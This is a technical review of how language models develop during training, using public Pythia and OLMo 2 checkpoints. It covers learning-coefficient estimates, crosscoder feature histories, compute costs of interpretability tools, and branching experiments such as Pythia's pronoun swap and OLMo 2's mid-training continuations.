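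The line is weaker evidence than its fit suggests. The team left some checkpoints out of the fits. They also excluded the last 37% of training, after step 90,000, because the original training runs appeared unstable. In all but the smallest models, the LLC estimate rises smoothly throughout the period studied, so anything else that rises with training will correlate with it. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. Another compression method, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, gave a looser relationship that flattened out late in training for the largest model.

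The estimates are also only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. For the largest model, the formula would then give less than a millionth of a bit per parameter. The straight line is therefore an observed pattern and does not confirm the formula.

Ji and colleagues did not test the sampler settings used in this study: a localisation strength of 300, an nβ of 30 and a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter. But their objection seems to apply, judging by the published numbers. With an nβ of 30, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by 3.3 on average, which is 33 times the limit Ji and colleagues set for preserving predictions. The link to compressibility could still be real, because rounding also disturbs every parameter at once. Both measurements may show how well a checkpoint withstands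 a large disturbance, which is useful but different from the LLC.

Urdshals and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026. Practice varies in other recent work. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which came out before the objection, uses a localisation strength of 50,000 on a 9-billion-parameter model. If the pull towards the checkpoint were the only constraint, this would keep parameters about 13 times closer to the checkpoint than a strength of 300 would. Ji and colleagues needed a strength of about 700,000 to keep displacements in Pythia to a twentieth of the typical weight. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) chooses settings mainly by inspecting plots of the loss during sampling, and leaves the robustness of this method to future work. These plots can level off even if the chain has settled where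 the model no longer works.

Cai treats the sampler's radius as the scale of the measurement and recommends comparing several radii. On this view, an estimate made with a large radius describes the landscape at a coarse scale, and reading it as a local property would be a mistake.

### Compute for the measurements

Ji and colleagues do not report the hardware, hours or storage they used, so the figures for their study are estimated from the numbers of passes and tokens. The SGLD sweep took about 16 million steps on batches of 1,024 tokens, or 16.5 billion tokens. If each token took as many operations as in training, the sweep used 5.5% of the original run's compute, or about 265 A100-hours at training speed. Small batches and 32-bit arithmetic would have made the sweep slower than that.

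Measuring curvature took more compute. Each of the 22,176 component–checkpoint pairs needed 192 products with the Fisher matrix and about 390 forward passes over 16,384 tokens. If each product takes as much work as two gradient calculations, and the team computed only the layers from the component onwards, the total is about a third of the operations used in training. The denser measurements on 33 components add roughly another quarter. The team used 64-bit arithmetic, which most training GPUs run many times slower than 16-bit, so this work could easily have taken longer than the 4,830 A100-hours of the original training run.

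The gain Fisher needs only four forward passes per pair, which adds up to about 0.16% of the training compute for all components and checkpoints. A researcher can therefore use the most specific of the three measures to find out when individual components become important, with a small fraction of the work. Storing the 154 checkpoints takes about 310 GB in a 16-bit format.

Urdshals and colleagues report that each LLC estimate on the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on one H200, a GPU with 141 GB of memory. Each estimate used 12,800 sequences, from four chains of 100 steps with 32 sequences per batch. Hoogland and colleagues used 31 times as many for each checkpoint of their small language model. Urdshals and colleagues do not give the number of checkpoints they measured. Measuring all 89 that Pythia provides between steps 2,000 and 90,000 would take about 310 H200-hours for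 this model, compared with the 33,500 A100-hours it took to train. Pythia lists the training compute for seven of the nine models, which totals 63,770 A100-hours.

### One run at each size

The public checkpoints made both studies possible without any new pretraining, but they come from one run per size. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurements for their panel of 33 components on newly generated bracket strings, and the median correlation between changes in Fisher trace and causal effect was 0.55 both times, so the result does not depend on the particular strings. The repeat does not test whether a training run with another seed would produce the same fall and late rise in the Fisher trace, or the same strong trend across components. The falling learning rate and the order of the data affect all components, and either could contribute to that trend.

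A second seed would need another full training run, and the researchers would also have to identify the circuit again, because heads in the same position may have different roles in different runs. The nine models that Urdshals and colleagues compared share one data order, so they are not nine independent tests. With the seeds that PolyPythias added, researchers could test the compressibility result at up to 410 million parameters, including whether the instability late in training recurs from run to run.

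## Following circuits and features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A tool that takes three hours to find a circuit or an internal concept in a finished model takes 462 hours to run on all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model. Some tools also produce a separate list of components or concepts for each checkpoint, so the researcher has to work out which entries correspond from one list to the next.

### Compute per checkpoint

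In the formulas below, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens the tool uses at each checkpoint. Between layers, the model computes d numbers for each token, called activations, where d is the model's width. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has a width of 2,048.

Benchmark scores and attention-pattern scores need only forward passes, which take 2NT operations. One attention-pattern score is the average attention weight a head places on the previous token. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) used a score of this kind to compare when previous-token heads appear in runs of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model with different seeds.

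A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. Training it adds only about 6dT operations to the forward passes. A lens turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. The usual trained version adjusts the activations with a d × d matrix, then applies the model's unembedding matrix, which scores each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Training one lens takes about 6d² + 4dV operations per token. For this Pythia model, V is 50,304, so the vocabulary scores account for 94% of those operations.

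Circuit discovery by patching runs the model on a normal sentence but replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from an altered sentence. If the prediction changes, the connection matters. Testing all E connections takes 2NTE operations. The model has about 27,500 connections between its components if each attention head's three inputs count separately. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) instead uses attribution, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients. Attribution is less accurate, but it takes the same number of passes regardless of model size.

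A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, called features, chosen so that combining a few of them can approximate any activation. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Training a dictionary of F features takes about 12dFT operations, plus another NT to run the model up to its middle layer.

The table applies these formulas to all 154 checkpoints, with a lens at each of 16 layers and about 30 forward passes' worth of work for attribution. The dictionary row uses 16,384 features and 400 million tokens, the settings that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) chose for models of this size in *Crosscoding Through Time*. The hours are based on each tool running as efficiently as training did, which small jobs rarely do.

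| Tool | Operations per checkpoint | Tokens (T) | Share of training compute | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or attention score | 2NT | 1 million | 0.02% | 0.8 |
| Lenses | T × (2N + 16 × (6d² + 4dV)) | 10 million | 0.8% | 37 |
| Circuit by attribution | 2NT × 30 | 1,000 | 0.0005% | 0.02 |
| Circuit by patching | 2NT × 27,500 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 23 |
| Sparse dictionary | T × (N + 12dF) | 400 million | 4.8% | 230 |

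Patching takes relatively little compute here only because the test text is about 70 short sentences. On a million tokens, it would take almost five times as much compute as training the model.

Saving the activations used to train dictionaries also takes a lot of storage. In a 16-bit format, the activations for 400 million tokens take up 1.6 TB per checkpoint, or 252 TB for all 154, compared with 310 GB for the checkpoints themselves. A researcher can recompute the activations instead of saving them, but then has to repeat the forward passes for every new dictionary.

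### The same circuit at different sizes

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four simple tasks through Pythia's training. In indirect object identification, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". The other tasks are choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and making a verb agree with its subject. Each task had 70 or 200 examples.

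At all 154 checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues measured performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion. Looking for circuits in the two largest models would have taken too much compute. At each checkpoint they ranked the connections by attribution score, then searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it. They limited the search to at most 5% of the connections.

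The abilities appeared after similar amounts of text at most model sizes, and so did the attention heads behind them. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the store example, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster. On indirect object identification, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than those between 410 million and 2.8 billion.

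The gaps between checkpoints could hide small differences in timing between sizes, and Pythia's shared data order could itself make the circuits appear together.

Individual heads changed roles long after the circuits had formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" faded and another took over, while performance stayed steady.

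To test whether the method of solving the task had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the name circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a third group promotes the remaining name. For each step, they took the total effect of all the heads that could contribute and calculated what share came from heads with the expected role. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. The roles therefore persisted, but a researcher who tracked only particular heads would have concluded that the circuit had broken down.

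### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Components keep their positions in the network throughout training, but features have no fixed labels. If a researcher trains a separate dictionary at each checkpoint, feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the next. Matching features afterwards is unreliable, because even two dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds contain partly different features.

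A crosscoder avoids the matching by training one dictionary on several checkpoints at once. For each token x, every checkpoint t supplies its own activations aₜ(x). Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₜ, and the crosscoder adds up the encoded activations to get a single list of feature strengths:

f(x) = σ(E₁a₁(x) + E₂a₂(x) + … + b)

The function σ sets weak values to zero, so only a few features are active for any token. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder matrix Dₜ, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

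âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ

Training reduces the total error of these reconstructions plus a penalty for using many features. The penalty depends on each feature's strength multiplied by its decoder norm, the length of its column in Dₜ. If a feature doesn't help rebuild a checkpoint's activations, the penalty pushes its decoder norm for that checkpoint towards zero. Researchers can therefore plot the norm across checkpoints and read a rise as the feature's appearance and a fall as its disappearance.

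Joint training does not save compute, because a crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint and so has about as many parameters as a set of separate dictionaries. Those parameters also all have to be in memory together. The benefit of joint training is that each feature keeps the same index at every checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 800 million tokens. The largest crosscoder for the smaller model had 98,304 features and nearly 5 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model itself. By the formula in the table, training this crosscoder took about 100 A100-hours, or about a tenth of the compute used to train the model. The crosscoder for the larger model took about 590 A100-hours, less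 than 2% of the compute used to train that model.

They found that some features exist in the untrained network, drop and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Most others begin to form around step 1,000. Around that step, most features also change direction so much that their new directions are almost at right angles to their old ones. In a sample of 100 features, those that another language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

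In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the structure of the induction circuit, in which induction depends on information about the previous token. But Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the smaller Pythia models soon after step 1,000. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as an induction feature only if it repeatedly responded to the second occurrence of a pattern and not the first, so their later dates may reflect specialised uses of induction that developed well after the basic mechanism.

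Bayazit and colleagues used much smaller crosscoders, each covering two or three checkpoints of a model with about 1 billion parameters. They estimate that training a crosscoder on one A100 took 6 hours for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. The formula gives 3 and 4.5 hours, so the estimate in the table's dictionary row is probably too low by a factor of two or three.

They also estimated how much setting each feature to zero at each checkpoint would hurt the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. They then divided each feature's effect at a checkpoint by its total across checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, for example, had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion.

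In Pythia, the important features changed from detectors of particular word endings, such as "-ans", to detectors of grammatical classes. This change continued between 4 and 286 billion training tokens, after accuracy on the task had levelled off. In the multilingual BLOOM model, features shared between languages replaced some that had been specific to one language.

### Tracking weights instead of activations

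A crosscoder can also work directly on a model's parameters. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied one to the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The crosscoder describes how each row changes during training, so it needs no text or forward passes. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the data are 50,304 rows at each of 32 checkpoints, whereas Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million activations per checkpoint.

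He and colleagues list up to 12 A100-hours for this model, including a comparison of three dictionary sizes. A crosscoder for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model or for OLMo 2 7B took 16 to 32 GPU-hours on A100s or H100s. These figures leave out the time to extract the matrices from the checkpoints.

They combined six measures of change, such as how far features rotate and how much their decoder norms change, and looked for a period when all six were high. In all three Pythia models, this period fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, within roughly the first 1% of training. In OLMo 2 7B, the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000 but was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). By step 1,000, simple classifiers could also recognise 35 broad word categories, such as animals, from the unembedding rows of the smallest of the three Pythia models.

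This early change affects other methods, because researchers often judge what a model has learned by what it predicts. At step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. A benchmark would date the ability too late, because the information was present before the unembedding matrix could turn it into a correct prediction. He and colleagues point out that lenses, and some of the head scores that Tigges and colleagues used, also depend on this matrix. The name-mover heads began to appear at about 2 billion tokens, when the matrix was still reorganising.

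To test what sets the timing, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, using about 85 hours on A40 GPUs in total. When they multiplied only the unembedding matrix's learning rate by 0.25, 1 or 4, the matrix's features typically peaked at step 128, 64 or 32, respectively. Final losses were nearly equal. They ran each setting only once, and in models this small the matrix holds 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

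### Choosing checkpoints

The easiest way to save compute is to analyse fewer checkpoints. Using 32 instead of 154 reduces the dictionary estimate from 230 A100-hours to about 48. Ge et al. and He et al. both used all 20 Pythia checkpoints before step 10,000 and only 12 from the rest of training. Most of their data therefore come from the first 7% of the run, where the model changes fastest. After step 34,000 their checkpoints are about 28 billion tokens apart, so they could miss a feature that appears and disappears between two checkpoints.

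For OLMo 2 7B, He and colleagues used 32 checkpoints between steps 150 and 928,000. Five come before step 1,000, where the regular series begins. They chose the checkpoints for all four models before training any crosscoder, so the results could not influence the choice.

Unequal spacing between checkpoints can distort a summary of how long features last. Ge and colleagues report that most features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints after they form. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, but for more than 99% of training. Lifetimes measured in steps or tokens would be easier to interpret.

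Bayazit and colleagues used measurements that need little compute to decide where to train crosscoders, which need more. They first plotted accuracy on the agreement task and the similarity between activations at different checkpoints, then trained crosscoders only around the largest changes. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. This works well for studying a visible change, but it can miss internal changes that neither measure picks up, and they acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions. Tigges and colleagues skipped checkpoints only when testing the three-step method in larger models, where they used about a third of the checkpoints.

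Researchers can also train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary. Only one dictionary then has to be in memory at a time, and if each new one needs only a tenth of the text, training it takes only a tenth of the compute. The saving would probably be small around step 1,000, when feature directions change almost completely. An inherited feature might also stay in the dictionary after the model has stopped using it, which would make it seem to last longer than it did.

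Lenses can also be made smaller. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniLens, which replaces the d × d matrix with the product of two narrow ones. A lens then has 2dr + d parameters instead of d² + d, where r is the width of the narrow matrices. At the paper's recommended r of 64, a lens for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model would have about 264,000 parameters instead of 4.2 million. With six lenses per layer and two more for the whole model, the lenses for all 154 checkpoints would have 4 billion parameters in total instead of 63 billion.

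The smaller matrices save storage but hardly any compute, because most of the compute goes into scoring the vocabulary. OmniLens can reduce that too, by training on only the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. In a test on GPT-2 with 256 tokens, this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB and made training 1.59 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. But the narrow lenses reproduce full ones poorly in early layers. At the first layer of GPT-2, the two gave the same most likely next token only 57% of the time.

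### False births and deaths

The main objection to all these feature histories is that the tool used to find features can make one seem to appear or disappear. He and colleagues found this in their own results. In their main crosscoder for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24% of features were strong early and then faded. When they trained another crosscoder on the same model, using 32 checkpoints that started at step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Removing the part of the original curves before step 256 still gave 25%, so the difference came from retraining the crosscoder without the earliest checkpoints. The low number of early-fading features in OLMo 2 7B may have the same explanation, since its first checkpoint is at step 150.

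The proportions of fading, lasting and late features also changed with the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty. The period of rapid change varied much less. It was the same for 20 of the 21 crosscoders He and colleagues trained on Pythia models, and the remaining crosscoder placed it in an adjacent period. The unembedding matrix moved most at step 256 or 512, slightly earlier, according to a measure that uses no dictionary. The evidence for an early reorganisation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how any single feature develops.

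Crosscoders trained on activations have another weakness, because all checkpoints share one list of feature strengths. If a feature is detected from a late checkpoint's activations, the decoder for an early checkpoint can use it even if the early model did not represent the concept. Ge and colleagues checked for this with probes that predicted when each feature was active from the activations of a single checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where decoder norms were higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using the norm to measure how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, although the check used a small crosscoder with 6,144 features.

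A crosscoder can also split one concept into two features that are active in slightly different contexts. If one is stronger early in training and the other later, the plot shows one feature disappearing and another appearing, even though the model changed gradually. Ge and colleagues saw splitting among very active features but describe it as rare. Comparing the features' directions and the texts that activate them can reveal such pairs.

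Interventions test whether the model uses a feature. Ge and colleagues removed the features with the largest estimated effects on three tasks. Removing a few tens of them destroyed performance, and keeping only a similar number recovered it. Bayazit and colleagues estimated effects from gradients, which takes less compute than removing features one by one but does not guarantee that the effects are causal.

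In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) show why such tests are needed. They used four standard methods to split the activations of seven language models into components, at eight checkpoints and six layers per model. They kept the fewest components needed for a given purpose and ran the rest of the model on those. Rebuilding the activations required 73% of the components, weighted by how strongly each was kept, while preserving the model's predictions required 6.6% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

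The activations rebuilt from that 6.6% were almost as far from the originals as a simple average would have been, so most of what a dictionary has to learn to rebuild activations may have little influence on the model's predictions. The exact percentages depend on how heavily each extra component is penalised, and Bernas and colleagues tested only one penalty strength.

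## Branching: resuming training from a checkpoint with one thing changed

Stored checkpoints show what changed during a run and when, but many things change between any two of them. *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, for example, tracked gender bias through Pythia's checkpoints and found that the 6.9-billion-parameter model came to predict "male" more accurately and confidently than "female". Over the same period, the model trained on more text, its general language ability improved and its learning rate fell. The pronouns in the training text may have caused the bias, but the measurements would look the same if something else had caused it.

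A branch can distinguish between these explanations because it changes only one thing from the original run. Any difference in the results is therefore caused by that change, provided the branch would have reproduced the original run without it.

### What an exact branch needs

A training step depends on more than the parameters. Leaving out weight decay and some small corrections, Adam makes three updates for each parameter, where g is the current gradient and η is the learning rate:

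m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

parameter ← parameter − η × m ÷ √v

The running averages m and v are the optimizer state. Two checkpoints with the same parameters but different averages will get different updates from the same batch. An exact branch therefore needs the parameters, both averages, the step number (which sets the learning rate) and the batches that came next in the original run. If a model trains with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, the branch also needs the state of the random-number generator, but Pythia was trained without dropout.

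A branch also has to run the same code as the original run. While training OLMo 2, Ai2 switched between two implementations of a small penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing too large. Both gave the same result in the forward pass, but Walsh and colleagues report that the backward passes differed, probably because of rounding, and the training curves diverged. The team saw no harm to the model, but abandoned that stretch of training and restarted from the point where the curves diverged.

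If the optimizer state is missing, both averages restart at zero, and Adam rescales them to make up for the missing history. The first update is then g ÷ √g², which is +1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the full learning rate. In an established run with Pythia's β₁ of 0.9, a parameter with mostly random gradients typically moves by only about 0.23 times the learning rate, because positive and negative gradients cancel out in m. The first step after the restart is about four times too large for such parameters, and the loss can jump before it recovers.

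A common remedy is re-warming, or starting the branch at a very low learning rate and raising it while the averages build up again. But this also changes the learning rate, so the original run is no longer a fair comparison. The researcher needs a second branch from the same checkpoint, with the same reset and re-warming but the original data, which doubles the compute.

Most outside researchers face this problem because the usual downloads of Pythia and OLMo omit the optimizer states. The announcement of open-sci-ref, a newer suite from the research groups Open-sci and OpenEuroLLM (2025), lists intermediate weights, logs and code but does not mention optimizer states.

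A researcher who has everything needed to resume training can test the setup by resuming with nothing changed and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, running 1,000 steps for this test takes about 230 A100-hours, or 0.7% of the full training run.

### Pythia's pronoun swap

Biderman and colleagues used branches to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect gender bias. They took Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end. They kept the saved optimizer state and the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also made a longer branch covering the last 63 billion tokens.

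They measured bias with two tests. WinoBias has sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as one about a mover and a librarian. In the team's version, the model must choose whether "him" or "her" can replace one of the occupations. The score is the share of cases in which it favors the stereotypical answer, so 0.5 is chance. CrowS-Pairs pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped one.

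The WinoBias score fell in every branch, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring the opposite ones. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at all sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models remained almost as good at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the swap did not reduce the bias by damaging general language ability.

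Because only the pronouns changed, this experiment is much better evidence of cause than a trend across checkpoints. It shows that the pronouns a model sees late in training can change its bias scores, but not that pronouns produced the original bias, since the models had already learned most of what they knew about occupations from unaltered text.

A lower score is also hard to interpret. A model that had learned to prefer "her" everywhere would score about 0.5 on WinoBias if half the stereotypes in the test were feminine, even if it still associated movers with men. This could explain some of the change in the smaller models, but not why the largest fell below 0.5. Each combination of size and length also had only one branch, and the CrowS-Pairs scores were noisy even within the original runs.

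The compute estimate comes from Pythia's GPU-hour table and assumes that training took as long on the deduplicated text as on the standard text. It should be close, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

| Model | Share retrained | Branch, A100-hours | Full run, A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 7% | 36 | 510 |
| 410M | 7% | 178 | 2,540 |
| 1.4B | 7% | 498 | 7,120 |
| 1.4B | 21% | 1,495 | 7,120 |
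| 6.9B | 7% | 2,345 | 33,500 |
| Total | | about 4,550 | about 50,800 |

The five branches took about 9% of the compute of five runs from scratch, and the largest model accounts for more than half of that. EleutherAI has published retrained models, so anyone can study their results without training anything. It advises against using them for anything except studying the influence of pronouns.

### Differences that come from any change at all

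Two branches can diverge even if the change between them is meaningless. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured this in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), using a 77-million-parameter model trained for 5,000 steps. They copied a checkpoint, added a random perturbation with a nominal size of 0.00001 to the copy's parameters, and continued training both versions on the same batches.

How often the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token depended heavily on the checkpoint. After 1,000 more steps of training, versions forked at step 2,000 disagreed about 27% of the time, while those forked at step 4,000 disagreed only 1 to 1.5% of the time. In both cases the loss on new text differed by at most 0.06 nats, the usual unit of loss for language models. On a test of physical common sense, the perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers but left accuracy at exactly 56%,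 because as many answers became correct as became incorrect.

Perturbing either of Adam's averages had about as much effect as perturbing the parameters, so even a slightly inaccurate optimizer state can matter. The contrast between sensitive and stable checkpoints appeared with all three seeds, though the sensitive checkpoint was at step 1,500 with one seed and step 3,500 with another. The effect was smaller in an OLMo 2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. After 1,000 steps, the most likely token differed in 2.3% of cases, and 64% of generated texts were still identical.

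Comparing a branch with the original run one answer at a time may therefore show many differences unrelated to the content of the change. Averages over many questions, such as Pythia's bias scores, are safer. A direct check is to train a sham branch, with a meaningless change of similar size, and test whether the real change has a larger or more consistent effect. A sham branch takes as much compute as a real one. The pronoun-swap study did not report any.

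### When is the outcome fixed?

Branches can also show how much of a run's outcome is still open at a given point. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a method for this called instability analysis. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on different random orders of the data. They then tested the networks on the straight line between the two results. If W₁ and W₂ are the final parameters, each network on the line has the parameters

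αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, every parameter is the average of its two final values. The barrier is the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two ends. If there is almost no barrier, both copies have ended up in the same low-error region, and the order of the data after step k did not affect which region they reached.

Frankle and colleagues tested 30 points on each line and treated a barrier below two percentage points as zero. All but the smallest of their image classifiers were unstable at the start of training. The barrier between copies trained separately from step 0 was so high that networks on the line did no better than guessing. The two mid-sized networks became stable after 1.5% and 3% of training, and two larger ones after 16% and 20%.

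Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. To check, the team gave each copy of the mid-sized networks a full-length run with a restarted learning-rate schedule, regardless of when it was made, and found the same barriers.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) removed the random data order by training both copies on identical batches, so the only difference was one small perturbation at the fork. In a small image classifier, changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to create a barrier at the end. The same kind of perturbation made 0.5% of the way through had much less effect, and after half of training only very large perturbations created a barrier.

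Kwok and colleagues also applied the method to language models, but only during fine-tuning, a short further training run on a specific task. They started from different pretraining checkpoints of MultiBERT, an older language model, and of OLMo. More pretraining did not always make the outcome more stable, so the pattern from image classifiers does not always hold for language models. On two of five language tasks, fine-tuning from MultiBERT's last checkpoint gave the largest barriers of the three checkpoints they tried. Fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems was also less stable after longer pretraining in some cases.

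In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured barriers after a much smaller change to language-model pretraining data. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters for 9,536 steps. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. For each of eight seeds, they trained one model on each of three versions of the passage and a twin with the batch unchanged, for a total of 32 runs. The four models for each seed were bit-for-bit identical at step 199, which the researchers confirmed on two machines.

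By the end of training, a changed model and its twin were 44% as far apart in parameter space as two runs with different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3% as high. One sequence had moved the model a long way, but within the same low-loss region. Because both models read the same data after step 200, this does not show that the model would have stayed in that region if the data order had changed, which is what Frankle and colleagues tested.

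Kwok and colleagues point out that networks in the same region, with no barrier between them, can still differ on individual examples. The sensitive checkpoint that Liu and colleagues found at step 2,000 was 40% of the way through training, well after the image classifiers had become stable. They measured disagreement between predictions rather than a barrier, so both findings can be true.

Instability analysis takes a lot of compute because each fork needs two child runs that continue to the end of training. Forks at 0, 1, 3, 10, 20 and 50% of training would take as much compute as 10.3 full runs. That is about 10,600 A100-hours for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and about 746,000 for the largest Pythia model. Using the original run as one of the two children at each fork would halve these figures.

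### OLMo 2's mid-training continuations

Ai2 made a similar set of branches for OLMo 2 to get a better model. The team took the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining and trained three copies on the same 50 billion tokens of selected data, each in a different random order and with the learning rate falling to zero. The released model is the average of the three. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, Ai2 trained three copies of each on 100 billion tokens and a fourth on 300 billion. It has also published separate continuations, so outsiders can compare them.

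Walsh and colleagues compared the average of three copies with the best single copy for six data mixtures and four sets of tests. The average was better in 21 of the 24 comparisons, equal in two and worse in one. They conclude that averaging consistently gives equal or better results, but the one exception was large. For one mixture, the best single copy scored 60.5% on 200 school mathematics problems and the average scored 43%.

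The average lies between the three copies, so its good scores suggest that usually no barrier separates them. By the end of pretraining, the order of the mid-training data therefore seems to have little effect on which region the model reaches. This evidence is indirect because the comparison uses test scores at a single point between the copies, not the loss along a line.

Branches trained on different data also started from the same checkpoint. This table shows some of the results as percentages. The general score is an average over mostly multiple-choice tests, and MMLU is a test of academic knowledge.

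| Data for the 50-billion-token branch | General | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branch (the checkpoint itself) | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web pages, reference works and code | 75.2 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages, reference works and mathematics | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

The branch trained on the original mixture is the control. The mathematics branch improved the general score by 6.1 points over the checkpoint, but the control gained 4.4 points from further training and a falling learning rate, so only 1.7 points can come from the new data. Those two factors don't explain the gain in mathematics, because the control did slightly worse than the checkpoint there.

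Ai2 also made 19 shorter branches to compare sources of mathematical text, using 130 billion tokens in total. In one of them, training on 576 million tokens raised the mathematics score from 28.5% to 63.5%. At the speed that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, that branch would take about 21 H100-hours, all 19 about 4,700, and the three 50-billion-token continuations about 5,400. Repeating the pretraining run would take about 141,000 H100-hours.

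A score on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these tests can detect an improvement of 35 points but not one of two or three. The branches also show what a model learns from mathematical text after it has read almost four trillion tokens. The same text might have a different effect early in training.

### Learning-rate schedules

Cosine schedules, such as Pythia's, make it hard to compare the effects of changes made at different times, because the learning rate falls over most of training and Adam's steps are roughly proportional to it. The learning rate was about 11% of its peak when the shorter pronoun branches began and about 19% when the longer one did. The sum of the learning rate over all steps is a rough measure of how far the parameters could move. The shorter branches, which cover the last 7% of training, account for only about 1.3% of this sum, and the longer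 one, which covers the last 21%, accounts for about 5%.

Suppose a researcher swapped the pronouns for the same number of steps starting 10% of the way through training. The learning rate would be about nine times as high as in the late branch. If the early swap had a larger effect, the cause could be the model's stage of development or just the higher learning rate.

With a constant learning rate, branches started at different times take steps of similar size, so this problem largely disappears. The schedule also has no planned end, so researchers can stop a branch once they have their answer or run it for longer than the original. OpenEuroLLM cites this flexibility as an advantage of the open-sci-ref models, which were all trained at a constant rate. These models have between 130 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and each was trained on up to a trillion tokens from one of eight datasets.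 Researchers can continue training from any checkpoint or cool it down by lowering the learning rate towards zero over a short final stretch.

The cool-down matters because a high learning rate keeps the parameters moving and makes the model look worse than it could be. Walsh and colleagues trained four versions of a model with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012. The versions with higher rates had a lower loss at first, but the versions with lower rates later overtook them. When the team cooled down each version's 300-billion-token checkpoint over 50 billion more tokens, all four reached nearly the same loss. Comparing the checkpoints before the cool-down would have exaggerated their differences.

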